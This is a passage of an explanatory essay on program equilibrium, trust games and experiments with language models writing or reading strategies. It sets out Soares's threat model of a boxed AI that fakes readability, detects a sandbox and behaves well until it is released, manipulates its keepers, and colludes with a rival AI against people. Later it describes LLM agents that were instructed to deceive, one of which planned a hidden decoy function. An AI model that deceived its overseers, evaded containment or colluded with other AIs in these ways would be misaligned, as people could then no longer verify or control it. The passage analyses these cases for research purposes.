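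The gain can be restored if Alice has a third option, partial trust, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust it has received. Partial trust pays 10 each if the robot cooperates, and −25 to Alice and 25 to Bob if it defects. Bob now has to keep the robot's chance of cooperating at about 88%, because below that Alice switches to partial trust and he earns less. At 88%, full trust is worth 5.9 to her, enough to cover the fee for looking. In equilibrium, Bob submits this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice looks about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. She averages 3.4 and Bob 17.2.

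Seeing less can even be an advantage. In the password example, a partner who sees only the probabilities learns that the owner will choose a password at random. That knowledge wouldn't help a thief, so the two can do business.

### Trading with an AI that people can't read

All these results assume that Alice can read the AI if she pays to. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* covers a case where one side can be read but can't read the other. Soares wrote it in 2022 to counter the hope that a powerful AI with alien goals would leave people a share of the universe because agents that follow logical decision theory cooperate with each other.

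His example is an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. People hold it in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. This is a trust game because the people act first and can lose everything, while the AI decides much later whether to hand over their half.

An agent that considers only the effects of its actions would give nothing to the people who released it, because the release has already happened. An agent that follows logical decision theory also considers whether they would have released it even if it was going to betray them. If they would have, it loses nothing by betraying them and doubles its paperclips.

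Let h be the probability that people release an AI that would keep its deal with them, and t the probability that they release one that would betray them. If released, the first gets half a universe and the second gets a whole one, so their expected gains are h/2 and t. Keeping the deal is therefore better for the AI only if h > 2t, meaning people are more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep the deal as one that would betray them.

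Soares imagines someone who can't meet this standard. They look at the code, put the chance of getting half the universe at 50%, and decide that an average of a quarter of the universe is better than they would get from the next AI. But they would have reasoned the same way about a treacherous AI whose code looked the same to them. For them t equals h, so the AI does best to betray them, and they should have put the chance at zero.

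Soares grants that an honest AI has a reason to make itself readable, but a dishonest AI has a stronger reason to fake readability. If released, an AI that keeps its side of the bargain gets half the universe, while one that only seems honest gets all of it. If the AI consists of numbers that nobody can interpret, a dishonest AI could give any argument for its honesty that an honest one could.

Running the AI in a sandbox, as Alice's programmer does, doesn't solve this. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from reality, but Soares expects that a superintelligence could. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run, and an AI can test for this with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers. A traitor could then behave well until it was out of the sandbox.

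#### Premises that have nothing to do with readability

The essay also gives reasons for pessimism that are separate from this one. Soares expects the AI to manipulate its keepers long before any bargain, and he expects the keepers to release it anyway because a competitor is close behind. He also thinks people couldn't specify what they want built with their half, since an English phrase may not match any concept the AI uses.

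Each of these could wreck a trade even if people could read the AI perfectly. Being unable to read the AI could also wreck a trade by itself. Soares assumes that the keepers can't be manipulated and really control the release before he makes his argument about readability, so a reader who rejects those assumptions still has to answer it.

Rival developers do matter to modelling in one way, because their AIs could make a deal with each other that leaves people out. A commenter on the essay describes two AIs, one that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, which a second laboratory will soon build. People offer the first AI half the universe. The second can offer it three-quarters for turning the people down and leaving the opportunity to the second AI. Both AIs gain, since the first gets ¾ instead of ½ and the second gets ¼ instead of nothing. The people get nothing, because each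 AI can predict whether the other will keep the bargain and the people can't predict what either AI will do.

### Could the stronger side make itself readable?

That commenter still thought that small bargains could work if people were immune to manipulation and could understand an AI that tried to be understood. People would have something the AI wants, and the AI could get it only by actually being an agent that keeps its side of the bargain.

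Soares's comparison of incentives doesn't refute this, because it shows only that a traitor would try harder than an honest AI, and whether the traitor can succeed depends on the test. In a program game, a weak reader could ask the stronger side for a proof that it will pay, since checking a proof is mechanical even if finding one takes enormous effort. If the proof system is sound and the code is genuine, a traitor has no such proof, so t is zero however much the traitor would gain from a fake.

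Such a proof would be hard to get. It would have to cover everything the AI and its successors later do, and the people would have to formally define what counts as paying. Cooper and colleagues have suggested that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output. The reply seems right in principle, but it describes an AI quite unlike the one Soares has in mind.

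Soares also answers that "those who can deal with devils, don't need to". Anyone who could verify that an AI would keep a complicated bargain could also verify that an AI is unconditionally good to people, which is a simpler property. They could therefore offer the captive AI 0.1% of the universe for writing the code of a benevolent one, and keep it suspended otherwise. This argument is convincing about verification but less so about building, since a person may be able to check a design without being able to produce it, and the scheme still relies on the captive to produce it.

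He adds that a captive that refused would be easy to replace. The same commenter doubted this, arguing that all the AIs people might build could adopt the policy of refusing anything below half, and that each would then do better on average than if they competed.

### Auditors, commitments and repeated dealings

If people can't read the AI, perhaps an auditor can. The argument only requires that release depend on what the AI will do, and a capable auditor who reported truthfully would ensure that. But people then need to predict the auditor, which is a second trust game. A traitor gains half a universe more from release than an honest AI does, so it could offer a very large bribe, and an auditor clever enough to read the AI may also be able to tell whether it would pay the bribe. Auditing helps when the auditor is easier to read than the AI, or would lose more from a false report than anyone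 could offer for one. If the auditor is another uninterpretable AI, people can't predict it either.

A binding commitment similarly shifts what Alice has to understand. Suppose Bobble deposits $130,000 with a bank, and Alice receives the deposit if her savings vanish. Stealing then earns Bobble $20,000 and cooperating earns it $25,000, so Alice needs to understand only the deposit, not Bobble's code, to trust it. This works because the bank is stronger than Bobble. The AI in the box may have no such bank, since the bargain is about what it does after it becomes more powerful than everyone else. If it made a commitment inside its own mind, people would have to be able to recognise that commitment and, as Soares notes, also rule out a hidden part that later overwrites it.

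When two players deal repeatedly, neither has to model the other, because each can respond to what the other has already done. Suppose Alice never simulates Bobble, renews their contract every year, and leaves for good after the first theft. If each year is followed by another with probability d, cooperating is worth 25/(1 − d) to Bobble and stealing is worth 150. When d is above 5/6, Bobble would lose more in future business by stealing than the theft would bring in, and this protects Alice.

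Releasing an AI from the box offers no such protection if the AI could take everything with a single betrayal. People could start with small stakes, but an AI that planned to betray them later would also behave well at first, so good conduct then shows little about what the AI would do when the stakes are large.

Outsiders might punish the betrayal instead. Soares considers whether alien civilisations would refuse to trade with an AI that had cheated its makers, but thinks they probably couldn't offer enough to outweigh half of the reachable universe. The commenter who described the two AIs was less sure. How much the outsiders could offer depends on how far their goals conflict with the AI's, which nobody knows.

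### Asking for much less

Another objection concerns the size of the payment. If the AI has to give up only a share s of the universe, paying is better for it when t < (1 − s)h, where t is a traitor's chance of release and h is an honest AI's. If the share is half, the traitor's chance must be less than half the honest AI's. If it is a millionth, the traitor's chance only has to be lower by more than one part in a million.

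A critic in the comments accepts Soares's case against misaligned AIs devoting a large share of their resources to what people want, but thinks he fails to rule out a small share. The critic thinks these AIs are somewhat likely to devote between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources to this, which would still be a great deal. But the critic adds that an AI might do this and also kill a huge number of people, in a conflict with them or in a race against other AIs.

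Soares compares the share represented by a single star system to the chance of guessing about 75 coin tosses in a row. He anticipated the objection that people are surely more likely than that to tell an honest AI from a traitor. He replies that people may well do better than chance across all the AIs they might build, but what counts is whether their decision about this particular AI depended on what it would do. After its release, the AI can study how they inspected it and may find that they never looked in the right place.

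An AI can pay only the inspectors whose decision depended on its conduct and betray the rest. In the formula, t equals h for inspectors who looked in the wrong place, so no payment to them is small enough to be worth making. The critic's small shares therefore need a basis other than the people's average skill, such as an AI that can't be sure how they decided or that cares slightly about them.

### Did earlier claims about cooperation imply the opposite?

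Commenters on the essay had a dispute about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped edit it and had co-written the paper by Barasz and colleagues. One reader recalled an argument Yudkowsky had made about 15 years earlier, about a game in which "smart" players could work out which rounds were private and "dumb" players couldn't. Yudkowsky had argued that the smart players should cooperate even in private, because the dumb ones would otherwise predict their defection and defect too.

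The reader took this to imply that people could cooperate with a superintelligence in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by building it and letting it treat them well. If so, Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that the essay attacks. Yudkowsky answered that his dumb players weren't human. They couldn't calculate which rounds were private, but they could simulate other players faithfully. The reader pointed out that the old discussion had been about a human, himself.

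Both have some support in the old comments. Yudkowsky wrote there that smart players can still lose if dumb players are "too dumb to simulate" them, and Soares relies on this exception. But Yudkowsky also applied the argument to the reader, and blamed any failure to cooperate on the reader's mistaken picture of what a smart player does. So the principle stayed the same, but the estimate of whether people can do the modelling changed, or at least became clearer.

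A third commenter argued that the comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma fails because people can't make their choice depend on the AI's. The reader objected that players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma can't do this either. The reader is right about the definition, but this doesn't support the hope of cooperation, since both players defect in the ordinary version.

### Reading source code needs no unusual decision theory

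The argument about the box uses logical decision theory, but program games don't require it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) corrects the occasional assumption that they do. An agent that follows causal decision theory, and so judges an action only by what it causes, will defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with two buttons. If it can submit a program instead, it can choose CliqueBot or FairBot for ordinary causal reasons, because showing its text to the other program can affect what that program does, just as showing someone a signed contract can affect what they do.

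On either theory, an AI in the box would have a reason to bind itself before the inspection if it could do so in a way that people could verify. An AI that made no such commitment and is already free won't pay if it follows causal decision theory, but it may if it follows logical decision theory and its release depended on whether it would pay.

A reader replied that if causal agents do best by committing to act like logical ones, then logical decision theory is the better theory. DiGiovanni thinks this conclusion is too strong. An agent benefits when its visible character leads others to treat it well, but that doesn't mean it should act as if it had shaped others' expectations when nobody ever had the chance to observe it.

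Agents that can commit must still choose what to commit to. If two sides can divide a gain in several ways, each has an incentive to commit to a high demand before learning the other's, so that the other has to give in. If both do this, their demands are incompatible and both lose. DiGiovanni argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove this incentive, because the obstacle is the other agent's strategy rather than a technical problem that both want to solve.

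### Trade without contact

In acausal trade, two parties exchange favours although they can never communicate or affect each other. They might live too far apart for light to travel between them. Each does the other a favour because it predicts that the other will return the favour if, and only if, it does so.

The parties have no contact, so neither can send a proof, pay a deposit or punish the other for cheating. They can only model each other. Without the other's source code, each would have to work out from general knowledge that a partner exists, what it wants and how it decides. If each managed to reconstruct the other's program, it could reason about that program as FairBot does. If only one managed it, the other could not base its choice on its partner's program and would have to cooperate or defect unconditionally, like CooperateBot or DefectBot.

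Readers of Soares's essay discussed a possible trade between Everett branches, the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. People might build a benevolent AI in some branches and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips in others. The question was whether survivors in the first kind of branch could make some paperclips in return for the other AI sparing people in the second.

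Whether the survivors would want to trade depends on how they value resources. Suppose there is one branch of each kind, and the survivors use 60% of their universe for paperclips in return for 40% of the other universe. The paperclip AI gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 universes of paperclips instead of 1. If the survivors also value resources in direct proportion, they get only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and should refuse. But if value grows with the square root of resources, each 40% is worth about 0.63 to them, for a total of about 1.26 instead of 1, so both sides gain.

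Soares doubted that the survivors' values are like this. He guessed that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones, so splitting resources between branches would lose value even if none were used up in trading. One reader strongly disagreed, saying she would value a tiny fraction of a universe nearly as much as all of it. Another objected that the lives of distant strangers don't lose their value just because there are already many people.

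The survivors would also have trouble finding out which AIs exist in other branches and what each would accept, because not every hostile AI wants paperclips. Soares suggests that perhaps 1% of branches survive, 1% fill up with paperclips, another 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on. He allows that the survivors might devote a few stars to a mixture of likely goals, and that people in many places might be left an asteroid in return. In that case the survivors' AI and the hostile one would do the predicting, and the people spared would benefit from the trade without taking part in it.

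Acausal trade also depends on decision theory in a way that program games do not. An agent that follows causal decision theory has no reason to help a partner whose behavior it can't influence. An agent that follows logical decision theory may have a reason, but only if its choice is tied to the partner's. DiGiovanni doubts that this is common. Two agents that endorse the same theory may still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence and calculate with different shortcuts, so one may help while the other doesn't. Programs that read each other can check for such differences, but parties without contact have to guess.

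## What happened when people and language models wrote the programs

The theorems about FairBot and similar programs describe programs that read each other without mistakes. People have also held tournaments in which entrants wrote working programs that read their opponents' source code, and researchers have since given the same task to language models.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong for programs that could see each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every program played every other program once, but did not play a copy of itself. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The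 program with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

Mennen received 21 entries. According to his report, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. None of the three programs looked at the opponent's code. Sy's program defected at random 80% of the time, and the other two chose each action half the time.

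Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, writes that attempts to analyse code in this tournament "failed so thoroughly" that the top three ignored it and played randomly. Mennen's report confirms what the top three did, but it covers a single run, and luck had a large effect on the order. Three of the entries were identical CooperateBots, and they scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times, and two programs that did read their opponent's code finished on top:

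| Entrant | What the program did | Score in Mennen's run | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| **selbram** | Defected in every game of Mennen's run | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Cooperated 20% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Cooperated 50% of the time | 36 | 32.5 |
| **rpglover64** | Cooperated 50% of the time | 38 | 32.0 |
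| **Three CooperateBots** | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

So random play was not the best strategy, but Glass is right that reading code achieved little. selbram's program scored roughly what a DefectBot would have, and the most successful program that read its opponents' code beat it by about one point.

Defection did well because too few opponents made their move depend on whether the program would cooperate. The averages imply that about 13 of a CooperateBot's 20 opponents cooperated with it. If selbram's program kept defecting in the reruns, about 8 of its 20 opponents cooperated, a difference of 25 percentage points. With these payoffs, cooperating raises a program's expected score only if it raises the opponent's chance of cooperating by more than 50 points, so defecting was still the better choice, as in the dominance argument.

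Quinn gave up three points by cooperating with the CooperateBots, but the averages imply that about two more of the other opponents cooperated with Quinn's program than with selbram's, and their cooperation was worth about four points. This was probably because some programs tested their opponents against a CooperateBot. The sample entry in the rules did this, cooperating with any program that would cooperate with a CooperateBot, a test that PrudentBot would have failed.

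#### Why the elaborate programs did badly

Many entrants had prepared for opponents as elaborate as their own programs. selbram's program was meant to simulate its opponent and copy the result, but only if the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. This check was supposed to catch CooperateBots and random programs. selbram had expected many more programs that copy their opponents, and a lot of mutual cooperation.

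HonoreDB's program was close to a simulation-based version of PrudentBot. It ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise copied what the opponent did to it. It scored 23, the second-lowest total. It cooperated with selbram's program, which defected, even though both programs were designed to copy their opponents. HonoreDB had removed parts of the program shortly before submitting it because they didn't work on other computers.

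A reader checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would have cooperated with any DefectBot. Some of these were CooperateBots, and some of the others had strange rules. One cooperated with selbram's program because the word "quine" appeared in selbram's code, and would have cooperated with a plain DefectBot because its code lacked "quine" and certain other words. Another entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it anyway.

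The tournament doesn't test the theorems about FairBot, because there is no sign that any entrant wrote a program that searches for proofs. It couldn't test CliqueBot either, since the rules excluded games against a copy and didn't let entrants share code. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't care how much the opponent gets, but the tournament's prize went to one winner, so entrants had a reason to lower a rival's score. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that tried to simulate it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1.

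### Tournaments with a built-in simulator

In 2013, entrants who wanted to run their opponent's code had to guard against code that never finished. The organiser of a second LessWrong tournament, which drew eleven programs in 2014, removed this difficulty. According to Glass, entrants could call a built-in function that ran the opponent in a sandbox, where it couldn't interfere with the program that called it.

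These programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which makes it hard to tell what simulation contributed, because a program can get cooperation by playing tit for tat without knowing anything about its opponent's code. One entry, AnderBot, cooperated on the first turn and then played tit for tat for ten turns, with no simulation at all.

A safe simulator also doesn't stop two programs from simulating each other forever. Epsilon-grounded FairBot avoids this by sometimes cooperating without simulating its opponent. One reader had already mentioned a "mimicbot with small epsilon" in the discussion of the 2013 results. Oesterheld later wrote a Scheme version of epsilon-grounded FairBot that reconstructs its own source code, and wrote up a test of it in a transparent Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in 2018.

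A later contest on the prediction-market site Manifold gave entrants even more help. Each program received its own code, the opponent's code, a simulation function and the history of play, according to the rules in *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma*. But a program could be at most 300 characters long, which left little room for analysis.

### How well language models predict a program

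The 2013 entrants had to put everything they understood about other programs into code before they knew which programs they would face, but a language model can read the opponent's code directly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well twelve models do this.

The researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public library of Python programs. For each one, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategy to find the right answer. To see whether the models relied on names such as "TitForTat", they repeated the test with comments and class names removed, and again with every name in the code replaced by a random string.

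| Model | Original code | Class names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **Kimi K2** | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **Mistral Small (24B)** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they answer by default. The figures for the other models come from a prompt that told them to think step by step, which made a large difference. Without it, Mistral Small was right only 40.2% of the time on the original code, worse than giving the same answer to every question would be if that answer were the commoner one. All the models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers, which make up 85 of the 239. Newer models have since replaced all of those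 in the table, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what models can do now.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a single game with those payoffs, cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting only if the predictor is more than 5/7 (about 71%) accurate. The best models are much more accurate than that.

But the test is easier than a program game in two ways. First, the strategies in the library react only to moves, and the models had to predict how each would treat a fixed cooperator, so they didn't have to solve the circular problem that FairBot solves. Second, the strategies weren't written to fool anyone. A player who wants to exploit a model that is right 88% of the time can look for a program the model gets wrong and submit it every time.

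Most of the strong models lost only a few points when the names were scrambled, so they did more than recognise labels. They may still have recognised famous strategies by their structure, since the library and the literature about it are public.

### Language models as authors

In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, write the programs. Two agents played each other in ten matches. Before each match, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, wrote a plan in English, and turned it into a Python program. The program received the opponent's current code as text and could analyse it during play.

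The agents differed only in their instructions. One type simply had to maximise its score. A cooperative type had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving its opponent, and could defend itself. A deceptive type could mislead its opponent whenever that helped. Every pairing of types played ten independent runs of two games:

- **The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma**, with ten rounds per match.
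- **The Coin Game**, where two players move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. Any coin earns the player who takes it 1 point, but taking the other player's colour costs the other player 2. Cooperating means leaving the other's coins alone.

All three types earned most when their opponent was cooperative. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs. In its classification, the deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, while the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences.

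It can be hard to hide something in open code. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move by simulating it, and to conceal this behind a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move` and a misleading comment. The program it then wrote contains neither, and anyone who reads it can see the simulation.

#### Who did the reading

The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still read that code between matches, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of their later strategies to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But the programs they wrote reacted mainly to moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat.

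This limits what we can learn about program equilibrium from the experiment. CliqueBot and FairBot make cooperation stable because a player who submits a different program immediately faces a different response. A tit-for-tat program responds to a defection one round later, whether or not it has seen its opponent's code. The agents also knew that a match lasted ten rounds. Standard theory predicts that fully rational players defect throughout such a match, so the agents' cooperation also came partly from habit or the prospect of further matches.

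#### Which types survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread in a population where higher-scoring types become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. Which one emerged depended on each type's starting share of the population.

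Duclaux and colleagues got a more favourable result from computed outcomes, but their library included bounded FairBot, and the language models wrote nothing comparable. The models' types are only instructions. "Deceptive" describes what an agent was allowed to do, so the agents in a stable deceptive population don't necessarily all defect.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the outcomes approximate program equilibria, which is generous, because they only compared three types of agent with each other and didn't search for other programs that might do better.

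#### Cooperating with similar programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran a smaller experiment to test whether language models could avoid CliqueBot's brittleness. They told two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, but didn't let the copies agree on a text. The programs could search the opponent's code for keywords and patterns but couldn't consult a language model.

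In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two CliqueBots by different authors would never have cooperated.

It is less clear that similarity caused the cooperation. The prompt suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive, and two programs that did only this would also cooperate almost all the time. The programs also played only each other. A match against a defector with similar-looking code would have shown whether they could distinguish it from a cooperator.

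### Strategies written in prose

If a language model reads the strategies, they don't have to be programs. Glass argues that once a program uses a model to summarise its opponent, the description determines what the program does, and the code around it can be removed. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, a strategy is a short English document, and a language model determines what it implies.

In each round one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them, so that both players get 30, or takes everything. The model reads both players' documents and uses the dictator's to decide whether to share with the recipient. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions in the main tournament. The tournament had nine strategies and 81 rounds, because each strategy was dictator once against each of the nine, including itself.

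Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Any two strategies meet in both roles, so their two rounds together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The dilemma is mild because cooperating gives the other player about five times what the cooperator gives up. By the formula for a reader who copies the action it predicts, cooperating yields more than defecting if the reader is right more than 60% of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 75%.

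The last column below scores the same 81 decisions with those usual payoffs.

| Strategy | When it shares | Glass's score | With 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 | 17 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | With cooperators that aren't "overly generous" | 59.01 | 20 |
| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 | 18 |
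| **Conditional cooperator** | With strategies that show norms of reciprocity | 56.30 | 16 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | With strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 | 15 |
| **Universalizability** | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 | 15 |
| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 | 14 |
| **Generous** | Always | 48.08 | 10 |
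| **Selfish** | Never | 40.43 | 11 |

Generous is CooperateBot and Selfish is DefectBot. Under Glass's payoffs they finish last, as the theory would suggest when opponents can read source code. Glass also finds that only the top three strategies aren't weakly dominated. For each of the other six, some strategy does at least as well against every opponent in the pool and better against at least one.

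Apart from Selfish, the top three are also the only strategies that never shared with a recipient that took from them, so no strategy in this pool can exploit them. Conditional cooperator shared with Chivalry, which took everything when the roles were reversed. Conditional cooperator's document instructs the model to look for norms of reciprocity. Chivalry has such norms, but they lead it to punish Conditional cooperator. FairBot can't make this mistake, because it checks only what the opponent will do to it.

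#### The dispute over CooperateBot returns

Chivalry punishes Conditional cooperator for taking from Generous. It acts like MamaBear, which cooperates only with agents that cooperate with BabyBear. Cooperation coalition, by contrast, punishes strategies for being too generous, including some that merely share with Generous-like strategies. As a result, Chivalry and the coalition take from each other, although both are meant to reward cooperation and deter exploitation.

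Which attitude scores higher depends on the size of the payoffs. The coalition shared with five fewer recipients than Mirror and saved 0.68 each time, about 3.38 in total. But Chivalry shared with Mirror and not with the coalition, which lost the coalition 3.43 and put it just behind Mirror. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the coalition would have saved five points and lost two, and won the tournament easily.

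Glass then modelled a population in which better-scoring strategies become more common. Under strong selection there were two stable outcomes:

- **Enforcement:** Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up a third of the population, and Generous all but disappears. About 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended here.
- **Protection:** Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous survive together, and the coalition nearly disappears. The other 20% ended here.

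In both outcomes almost everyone shares, and total welfare differs by only 0.3%. Protection is stable only if the recipient gains more than four times what the giver loses by sharing. With the usual payoffs the recipient gains twice what the giver loses, so Chivalry couldn't protect the CooperateBots for long.

These results depend on the nine strategies in the pool, and Glass notes that adding even one more could change them.

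#### Judgement in place of proof

Mirror's rule is ambiguous in the same way as the one Rubinstein rejected, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C". Two Mirrors satisfy the rule if both share or if both take. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but in Glass's tournament the outcome between two Mirrors depends on what the language model chooses.

In one round, Mirror was the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. To determine whether Universalizability would share with Mirror, Opus had to work out whether copies of Mirror would share with each other. It compared Mirror to tit for tat, called the strategy "cooperative in nature", and concluded that they would. Glass accepts that logic doesn't require this answer, but defends it as what someone writing such a rule would have intended. If a model resolved the ambiguity the other way, two Mirrors with the same documents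 would take from each other.

Judgement has an advantage over comparing texts because a model can recognise the same idea in different words. Proof-based cooperation is also less brittle than CliqueBot's, contrary to what Glass suggests. FairBot cooperates with differently written FairBots as long as the proof exists and fits its budget. Unlike FairBot, a model can read rules that nobody could state formally, such as "kind" or "overly generous", but it can also misread them.

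To see how much the decisions depended on which model read the programs, Glass had two other models repeat all 81. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78. An older Claude model replaced Fable in eight rounds that Fable's safety filter had blocked. The disagreements involved five decisions, all borderline, such as whether Anti-exploiter was generous enough for the coalition to punish.

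Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence of accurate reading than it looks. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could check a program's behaviour by running it, but a model decides what Glass's documents do. In the main tournament, Opus predicted how Mirror's opponents would act and also made those opponents' decisions, so it was largely predicting itself. The high agreement between models suggests that a different model would have predicted nearly as well on these nine documents, which total about 500 words. It is little evidence about longer documents, or about documents written to be misread.

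Glass's game also guarantees that a player's document determines what it does. Outside the game, Glass notes, a reader would have to learn another agent's strategy by testing and observing it, and the agent may be trying to look better than it is.
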